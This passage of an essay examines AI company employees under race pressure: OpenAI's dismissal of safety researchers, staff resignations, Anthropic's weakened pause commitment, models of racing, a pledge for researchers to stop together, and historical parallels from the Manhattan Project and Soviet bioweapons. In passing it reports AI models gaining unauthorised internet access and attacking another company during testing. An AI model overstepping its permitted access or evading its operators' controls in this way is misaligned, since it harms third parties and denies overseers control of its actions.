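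Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. A model is monitorable if people can tell what it is doing, mainly by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing any material, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

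All three deny leaking a story to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They say it damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that the researchers had "violated clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

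The main disagreement is over whether the policies were clear. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss Korbak if he ignored written rules on what staff could tell METR, but if it was making up the rules during the investigation, it punished him for guessing wrong. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules as they stood at the time, which it could do without revealing any of the information involved.

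OpenAI's account is plausible in some respects. Nearly 400 of its employees, including its chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", and there is no sign that it punished them. A company investigating a security breach also has good reason to control who sees the details. But all three researchers had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal, and two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. It is also odd that a single charge covers both an email opened by accident and months of talks with outsiders.

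Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he said it mattered a great deal what kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported his remarks in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

The letter's main complaint is the dismissals' effect on the remaining staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Such fear depends only on what the remaining staff believe, whether or not the dismissals were justified. In the earlier example of 50 insiders, if fear halved each person's 1% chance of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report would drop from 39% to 22%.

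Nobody has published a survey on whether OpenAI's staff have become more afraid. The three researchers knew many of their former colleagues well, but they also had an obvious stake in the answer.

Whistleblower law probably gives little protection to people in the researchers' position. California's SB 53 does not cover reports to an outside nonprofit such as METR, and the researchers do not claim to have been reporting a violation. They say that talking to outsiders was part of their jobs, so they had no reason to use a whistleblowing channel.

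### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the published policy on severe risks from its models, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. His departure has no known link to the dismissals. Public resignations were no longer unusual by then. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* describes several at OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February, including Zoë Hitzig's, which she announced in The New York Times.

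Robinson, who wrote many of OpenAI's safety rules, argued in his essay that the company's "broken" culture was a bigger problem than a lack of rules. He said that its sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

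The case for releasing models early is that millions of users find problems that no internal test would reveal. That works well when failures are small enough to fix afterwards, but not when they could be as serious as a nuclear meltdown. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. It happened during an internal test, so releasing models more slowly would not have prevented it. OpenAI would have had to be more careful about the test, which fits Robinson's view that the problem goes deeper than the company's launch procedures.

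If he is right, the law can help only in part, because employees can complete every step that a published framework requires but rush them, which would leave their colleagues with many concerns but no violation to report.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Some cynical readers noted that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience have often become rich first, and suggested that such people should disclose how many shares they own and have sold.

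Wealth probably makes it easier for AI company staff to leave and speak publicly about safety. That does not show that their warnings are insincere, since someone who has already sold their shares has less to lose by being frank. A greater concern is that if people can afford to speak out only after several years of high pay, newer employees may see the same problems and keep quiet.

### What OpenAI did in the same months

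Meanwhile, OpenAI made several changes like those worried staff had been asking for. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a further slowdown, pausing some training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed voluntarily pausing alongside rival companies. On 12 September, he publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

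OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company published its account of this period, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation use them. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for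 AI as rigorous as those in such industries.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements for four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. By 1 December, the company had proposed that all developers prove their safeguards work at agreed thresholds before building more capable models, starting with how well people can monitor those models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not yet define the first threshold or how to pass it.

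### Did staff bring about these changes?

Many of the changes followed warnings by staff, but other events also came just before the changes, and some of those events explain them better than the warnings do.

| What OpenAI did | What else could explain it | Known link to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training, August | Hugging Face incident; signs that a new model might reach a critical risk level | Timing only |
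| Promised evaluators access like that of employees, 12 September | METR's work on the incident; pressure from lawmakers | Timing only |
| Paused training again, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | None |
| Called for safety documents before training, 28 September | Both security incidents | Wang had co-led the safety case programme |
| Brought in outside assessors, November | Altman's promise in September | The dismissed researchers had urged OpenAI to keep it |
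| Proposed shared thresholds, by 1 December | Fear of losing ground by slowing down alone | Balesni had worked on similar commitments between companies |

Security incidents explain the pauses best. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's new measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. Beatrice Nolan reports that OpenAI had already pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework, so OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful.

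Comparing 2024 with 2026 also suggests that staff warnings alone were not enough to make OpenAI stop. In 2024, Leike and several of his colleagues left with very similar complaints, but no model had recently attacked another company, and OpenAI dissolved their team. In 2026, staff complained after an incident, and the company paused training. Two cases cannot prove much, especially since far more people spoke up the second time.

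Government pressure would also make a company want to look careful, whatever its own staff thought. In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the recent behaviour of AI systems a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Federal officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

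OpenAI's planned share sale gives it a similar motive. Investors do not want to buy shares in a company whose next experiment might hack a bank, and an outside assessor's report could reassure them. But a share sale also gives a company a reason to avoid expensive delays, so it better explains why OpenAI would use outside assessors than why it would pause. A shortage of computing power may have made it easier to pause. In September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Pausing training could perhaps have freed computers to serve customers.

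Siddiqui links Altman's talk of a joint pause to resignations, warnings from former researchers, and the security incidents. This is probably the best evidence that staff pressure had some effect on the company's leaders. But that pressure led only to a discussion at a meeting, and OpenAI next paused only after another model had reached the internet.

Staff had a clearer influence through their ordinary work. Wang had co-led the work on safety cases before OpenAI published its guidelines, and the researchers' letter credits her with the term "pacing". Balesni was trying to get companies to agree on monitorability two months before OpenAI proposed making it the first shared threshold. When the incidents forced OpenAI's leaders to act, staff had already worked out much of what to do. Staff could have this influence without threatening anyone, but only while they worked there, and OpenAI had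 fired both Wang and Balesni by the time it made the proposal.

Altman had promised outside assessors access almost a month before the letter, so it could not have given OpenAI the idea of using them. But the letter may have made the promise harder to abandon, because the researchers had warned publicly that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Dropping METR would then have seemed to prove them right.

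How much the assessors learn will depend partly on what staff are willing to tell them. An assessor with access to test results may still need an employee to explain which tests the company dropped or why a result looks too good. Employees who remember that OpenAI fired Korbak after he worked with METR will want to know exactly what they may say. Clear and generous rules from OpenAI would let them take a concern to METR as part of their normal work, without resigning or becoming whistleblowers. If the rules are unclear, many will probably answer only the questions they are asked.

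## What belief in a race does to an employee's choice

Many employees who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe keep building it. Some think their own work is harmless or that the benefits outweigh the risks. Others believe they are racing rivals who would build it anyway. An employee who believes this can see a danger clearly and still think the responsible choice is to keep working.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

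Jacob Coxon rejected this reasoning and resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He thought many people at OpenAI did not understand how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff did, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in Calcalist). Coxon called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble". He left the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

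Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, the people with the most say in the company already understand the danger, so explaining it to them again will not change much.

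Some critics think such warnings are marketing, meant to make AI look powerful and raise the companies' value. Coxon had little reason to promote Anthropic in this way. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Since all three agreed about the danger, their views of the race may well explain why only Coxon left. But there are other possible reasons. Coxon worked on training models, while Hubinger and Marks lead safety research that they may consider worth doing however the race turns out. They had probably also been at Anthropic long enough to own shares.

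Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify pushing ahead.

### Why carrying on can look safer

Suppose two companies are trying to build the same powerful system, and only the first one built matters. An employee thinks that their own company's system would carry a 10% risk of disaster and the rival's 20%, because the rival is less careful. Their company has a 40% chance of being first. If it goes on, the overall risk is

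**0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%**

If the company stops, the rival is certain to be first and the risk of disaster is 20%. If it continues, the risk is 16%, which may terrify the employee but still looks safer than stopping.

These figures describe a choice by the whole company, and one engineer has much less influence. If an engineer's departure lowers the company's chance of being first from 40% to 39.9%, the overall risk rises only from 16% to 16.01%. A safety researcher has more reason to stay. If their work reduces the risk from their own company's system from 10% to 9.5%, the overall risk falls to 15.8%.

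The example also rests on assumptions about rivals that employees cannot easily check. The rival's 20% risk is partly a result of the race, since a company with a competitor close behind has less time for testing. If the rival became more careful once the pressure eased, its risk might fall to 14%, and stopping would then be the safer choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Nobody knows how much more careful a real rival would become. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but Nolan reports that they did so while investigating incidents involving their own models, so their pauses do not show how one company responds when another stops.

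The choice also depends on how much the employee would mind the rival winning. A 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, includes this as "enmity" between competitors. Suppose again that stopping would cut the rival's risk to 14%, and that the employee counts a safe win by their own company as 1, a safe win by the rival as 0.9 and a disaster as 0. Stopping then scores about 0.77 and continuing about 0.79, so even a mild preference for their own side outweighs the lower risk. Owning shares in the company has a similar effect, because they are worth more if it wins.

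Staff at every company may think that theirs is the careful one. If the rival's employees also put their own system's risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, at least one group is wrong. If the true figure is 20% for both, the overall risk is 20% whether or not the company stops, so continuing does not reduce it. Yet both workforces carry on, each convinced that it is protecting the world from the other's system. The mistake is easy to make because employees see their own company's precautions every day and a rival's only from outside. Published comparisons such as Stelling and colleagues' help only a little, because they assess written policies rather than behaviour.

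Finally, suppose a binding rule makes every company slow down, and the risk falls to 5% whichever company is first. No company can achieve that alone, which is why someone can believe in the race, keep working and still sign a petition such as "Pacing the Frontier". The prospect of a rule also strengthens the case for stopping. If no rule were otherwise likely, a public halt with a 27% chance of producing one would be slightly safer than continuing.

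| Assumption | Risk if the company goes on | Risk if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 16% | 20% |
| Stopping eases the pressure on the rival | 16% | 14% |
| Both systems really carry a 20% risk | 20% | 20% |
| A binding rule slows everyone | 5% | 5% |

### Why companies race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the same problem from the companies' side in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays the system.

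When more companies compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, AGI has a negative expected value for the companies building it, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

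In an invented example, two identical companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, while each company loses 300 in a disaster. A company that races has a 40% chance of a safe win, an average gain of 40, and a 20% chance of a disaster, an average loss of 60, so it expects to lose 20. If it drops out and the other company's risk stays at 20%, it expects to lose 60. It therefore races, although both would be better off if neither did. Dropping out is better only if it cuts the other company's risk to below about 7%.

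*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a problem of when to invest and reaches a similar conclusion. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", companies invest and release as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could still deter unsafe releases.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that if a company convinces its rivals that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too. This undermines the assumption that a rival's risk is fixed. Common rules for every company would also relieve the pressure to race, so companies may have selfish reasons to ask for regulation. People who leave to found another company usually add to the pressure. The main exception in the model is a publicly supported project that puts safety first.

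In the model, each company is a single decision-maker that can allocate its resources freely. But many of an AI company's most valuable resources are people, who may refuse the work. If researchers demand more pay for a rushed project than for a careful one, rushing costs the company more. Staff could also make a company's promise to slow down more credible. A rival has little reason to trust a press release, but it might believe the promise if it knew that a hundred leading researchers would leave if the company broke it.

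However, employees face the same trap as companies. A disaster would affect them wherever they worked, and one resignation hardly changes the risk, so someone who quits gives up their pay for very little. Employees might all prefer that everyone stopped, but still not have much reason to stop first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has openly used the race to justify weakening one of its own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

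Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

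In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. The company had found it harder than expected to tell when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high either. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness and growth, and a company might not be able to carry out some of the strongest security measures without a government's help.

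Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if Anthropic had paused alone, outsiders would probably have seen it as a false alarm, because the company could not yet prove the danger to them. He thinks pausing alone to raise the alarm could be the best option in some circumstances, but he does not want the company to commit to it in advance. He also thought the old policy had put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because meeting the policy's higher security standards could have required a pause of several years.

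The old promise was never absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

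Version 3.0 contains conditional promises instead. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic has therefore not promised to wait when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation that people who believe in the race think they are in.

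The change also affects what employees can enforce. An Anthropic researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to train could once say that the company had promised to wait. Now they can often say only that going ahead is unwise, much like Google's staff after their company dropped its weapons pledge. But under the new policy, Anthropic also promises to show most staff its full risk reports, including the parts it removes before publication. More people can therefore notice if the public version is misleading, and they can report it anonymously.

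### How a shared belief keeps people quiet

Such access helps only if the people who read the reports are willing to speak up. Belief in a race can keep people quiet even if they would readily report an ordinary fraud.

In the starting example, suppose an employee learns that their company has skipped a safety test. Reporting it would delay the company and lower its chance of being first from 40% to 30%. If the test changed nothing, the overall risk of disaster would rise from 16% to 17%. Reporting would lower that risk only if the test cut the risk from the company's own system from 10% to below 6.7%. An employee can rarely be sure that a single test would reduce the risk that much, so they may stay silent and consider that the careful choice.

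When one person makes this mistake, a colleague may still report the problem. In the earlier example of 50 insiders who decided independently, the chance of at least one report was about 39%. But people who joined for the same mission and hear the same arguments from the same leaders may all accept the same excuse. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all 50 think the race justifies the breach, in which case each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it. There is a 20% chance that none of them thinks so, and each then has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one report is

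**0.8 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 12%**

With the same regulator and inspectors as in the earlier example, the shared belief lowers the company's chance of getting caught from 18% to about 9%.

In a group this small, the chance of a report falls mostly because people are less willing to report on average. If the 50 decided independently with the same average chance of reporting, 0.28%, the chance of at least one report would be 13%, barely higher than if they all accepted or rejected the excuse together. Sharing the belief matters much more in a large group. With 500 insiders, the chance of a report would be about 75% if they decided independently, but only about 51% if they decided together. A company with a strong common culture may therefore be able to keep a secret among many more people.

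If all 50 insiders at a company accept the excuse, the chance that any of them reports a breach might be about 5%. If one of them rejects it and has a 20% chance of reporting, the overall chance rises to 24%. When someone like Coxon resigns because they reject the race, the company may lose the person most likely to report a future breach.

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI company employees believe in the race or how that belief affects their willingness to report. Hubinger and Marks spoke freely, but about a general danger that their company's leaders also discuss in public. Reporting a specific breach that might delay their own company would take more courage.

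### "Someone else will do it"

People have long used a similar argument to defend taking a harmful job. Some wartime physicists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build it first. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and admits it would be better if nobody did it, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that the same defence would excuse a hired killer.

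Glover judges actions by their consequences, so if taking the job really made no difference, he would not consider it wrong. But he thinks people usually overlook some of the consequences. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful work that the other applicants might not have done. A refusal on principle can influence colleagues, while someone who does the work and campaigns against it looks like a hypocrite. Refusals can also prompt more refusals, much as people sell a currency because others are selling it.

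These effects do not always make refusal the right choice. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job might be right to take the work. His argument is stronger for someone whose refusal attracts attention, such as Coxon, whose resignation post had over 115 million views within days.

A different excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story that Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) also describes. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. In the same way, if a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by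 a year, each is responsible for about nine hours. But this does not answer a researcher who says that a replacement would have contributed the same nine hours.

MacAskill (2014) develops the argument about replacements in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. A charity doctor who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of only one life a week if the next applicant would have saved nine. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company may do no extra harm, because someone else would have done the same job, and can do good by donating much of the salary. MacAskill does not extend this to jobs such as contract killing, partly because he sees strong moral objections to them that do not depend on the consequences.

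For AI company staff, the argument that someone else would do the work anyway depends on how good the replacement would be. If a leading researcher's replacement would be 20% slower, the researcher's departure slows the company down. The excuse is therefore weakest for the people the race most depends on. They can still argue that a rival company would overtake their own, but that relies on the assumptions about rivals in the starting example.

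Some people won't take part in harm even if their refusal changes nothing. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's statement that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but thinks it can lead them to value their own moral purity above other people's lives. Many participants in Schneider and colleagues' second experiment seem to have followed something like this principle.

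### The case for staying

Another reason to stay is to make the work less harmful. In a teaching case from the Online Ethics Center, Gerald considers a job at a pesticide company, and a friend suggests that he could steer the company towards less harmful products. AI researchers can similarly argue that if every careful person left, less careful people would run the safety tests and few would remain to object.

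But safety work can also help a company race. Suppose a researcher's work cuts the risk from their own company's system from 10% to 9.5%, which lowers the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points. The work also reassures customers, so the company grows faster and the rival takes less care over safety to keep up. If the rival's risk rises from 20% to 20.5%, that adds 0.3 points, and the researcher's work has raised the overall risk by 0.1 points. Nobody can measure effects this small, so people can easily believe whichever answer suits them.

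People who stay may also change their minds for bad reasons. The Online Ethics Center warns that Gerald would work among believers, might find it hard to get another job, and could talk himself into thinking that the company's work was necessary. Glover doubts that people who keep up a pretence at work can stop it from spreading to the rest of their lives. Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as a release without a promised test, and showing the list to someone outside the company. If they keep finding reasons to change the list, the company probably has more influence on them than they have on it.

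An employee who believes in the race can also stay and say publicly that governments should stop everyone, including their own employer. They give up less than they would by resigning, and speaking out makes it harder for others to assume that the people building AI must think it is safe.

### Promising to stop together

The starting example assumed that the rival would go on. The company's safer choice is then to go on too, because the risk is 16% if it does and 20% if it stops. If the rival stops, the company's safer choice is to stop too, which lowers the risk from 10% to zero. An employee who cares only about safety should therefore want their company to do whatever the rival does.

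People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a central belief of those who favour racing, and both it and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* dispute the belief. The comparison fits someone who mainly wants to win, but someone who mainly fears a disaster would gladly stop if they could be sure that others would too.

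A conditional pledge could give them that assurance. Each person promises to act if a stated number of others make the same promise, so nobody has to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes one for AI researchers. If at least N employees at each frontier AI company signed, all the signers would spend at least K months doing no work to make AI more capable. They could take leave, walk out or insist on doing only safety research.

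The post leaves N and K open. It suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would verify where signers worked, keep their names secret and publish the number at each company under labels such as "Org. A". It would release the names only if every company reached N. Researchers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect without revealing their own names.

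The author had no plans to run the scheme but thought it could be useful even if it never took effect. If many researchers signed, that would show they were willing to make a real sacrifice for a slowdown, which is stronger evidence than a petition. If few did, that would weaken the argument that governments can leave the industry to regulate itself.

Requiring every company to take part protects signers from helping a rival, but it also lets the staff of one company block the whole pledge. If each of the seven companies had an independent 70% chance of reaching N, all seven would do so 8% of the time. Leaving out the companies least likely to reach N would make the pledge easier to trigger but would let those companies catch up. One commenter estimated that the developers they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the help of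 xAI's staff. Researchers in China might face worse consequences than losing their jobs.

Only about 60 people at Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, which would have fallen short of an N of 100 even though signers gave up little. Yet 100 people would be only about 1% of OpenAI's estimated workforce, and the company could probably manage without them for a few months unless they included researchers it could not replace. A higher N would do more to slow development but be harder to reach. The organisers could instead require a certain share of the people who train the most capable models, but they would first have to find out who those people were.

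Nothing forces signers to keep their pledge. Some may sign because they expect it never to take effect, then find reasons to keep working if it does. Publishing their names would put pressure on them, but it would also let employers see whom to dismiss, and foreign staff who were dismissed could lose their visas. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, but people trying to stop the whole industry could not count on a similar offer from another AI company. A fund that replaced their lost pay would help, though it would not solve the visa problem.

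Companies could also undermine the pledge before it took effect. The author admits that there is no risk-free way to verify a work email address, so an employer might identify the signers early and offer large bonuses to those whose absence would hurt most. Automation also threatens the pledge. The author told the commenter that companies still needed their researchers, but that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

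Pledges between companies avoid some of these problems, because far fewer parties have to agree and a company can stop its own work without anyone defying an employer. But each company would need to know that the others had stopped. Anthropic's conditional promises leave the company to judge whether its competitors' safeguards are good enough, and it may often lack the information to do so.

Insiders could help enforce an agreed pause in training, because a company that secretly continued would have to hide it from the people who run its computers or persuade them to keep quiet. Persuading them would be harder than during a race. If rivals had stopped and independent inspectors could confirm it, employees could no longer excuse the breach by saying everyone else was doing the same.

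## Scientists in earlier weapons and research races

If belief in a race keeps employees quiet, more of them should object once they learn that the rival has stopped. Nobody can test this at AI companies yet, because their rivals haven't stopped. Two secret weapons programmes, the American atomic bomb project and the Soviet biological weapons programme, provide a historical test. Their staff worked to match an enemy effort that had ended or had never come close to succeeding.

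### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, recruited many scientists who feared that Germany would get one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined its laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944, soon doubted that Germany could. He reasoned that if the Americans needed so long, the Germans were unlikely to be faster. He stayed anyway because the Germans might find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*.

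In late 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat explains why his colleagues stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide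 how to use their work.

Rotblat's explanation rests on conversations, some held much later, so it cannot show how common each reason was. But it suggests that fear of Germany brought many people into the project and that other motives kept them there. He wrote that he himself could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

Colleagues who might have followed Rotblat also had no way of knowing that he had left because of the bomb. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat easily disproved the main allegations, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was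 that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Organised protest came about six months later, after Germany had surrendered, and at the project's Chicago laboratory rather than Los Alamos. On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The news led the physicist James Franck to form his own committee, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Its seven members finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) on 11 June. They warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and proposed demonstrating the weapon on a desert or barren island first. Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but on 21 June the government's committee reaffirmed its decision, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

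Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed terms of surrender and refused them. In a cover letter of 4 July (Szilard, 1945), he reminded colleagues at other sites that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although those Germans would have risked far more than the scientists by speaking out. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signatures and was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test.

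Truman never saw the petition. *Unexpected Opposition* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran Los Alamos, stopped it there. The Chicago copy went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project and disliked Szilard. Groves held it until August, and an assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

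Groves also had the Chicago scientists polled. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Officials nevertheless reported that 87% favoured some military use. To reach that total, they must have counted the 26% who wanted to explode a bomb in the United States in front of Japanese observers.

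The protest was in Chicago partly because the laboratory there had finished most of its work on the bomb. Its scientists had more time to think about the consequences, but they had lost most of their leverage. If all 70 signers had resigned in July 1945, the bomb would probably still have been ready in August. Scientists at Los Alamos could have delayed it, but they were hurrying to finish.

Objections therefore increased only modestly after the German threat ended. Franck and Szilard wanted to limit how the government used the bomb, but did not ask it to stop building one. They were partly concerned about a future arms race, since they expected a surprise attack on Japan to make it harder to agree on controls with the Soviet Union.

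### An American programme that had already ended

Soviet biological weapons staff worked under a similar belief for much longer. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them. But Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their programme only months earlier. The programme violated the treaty continuously from the time it took effect in 1975. The treaty had no provision for on-site inspections.

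The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities. Biopreparat, its supposedly civilian branch, employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001).

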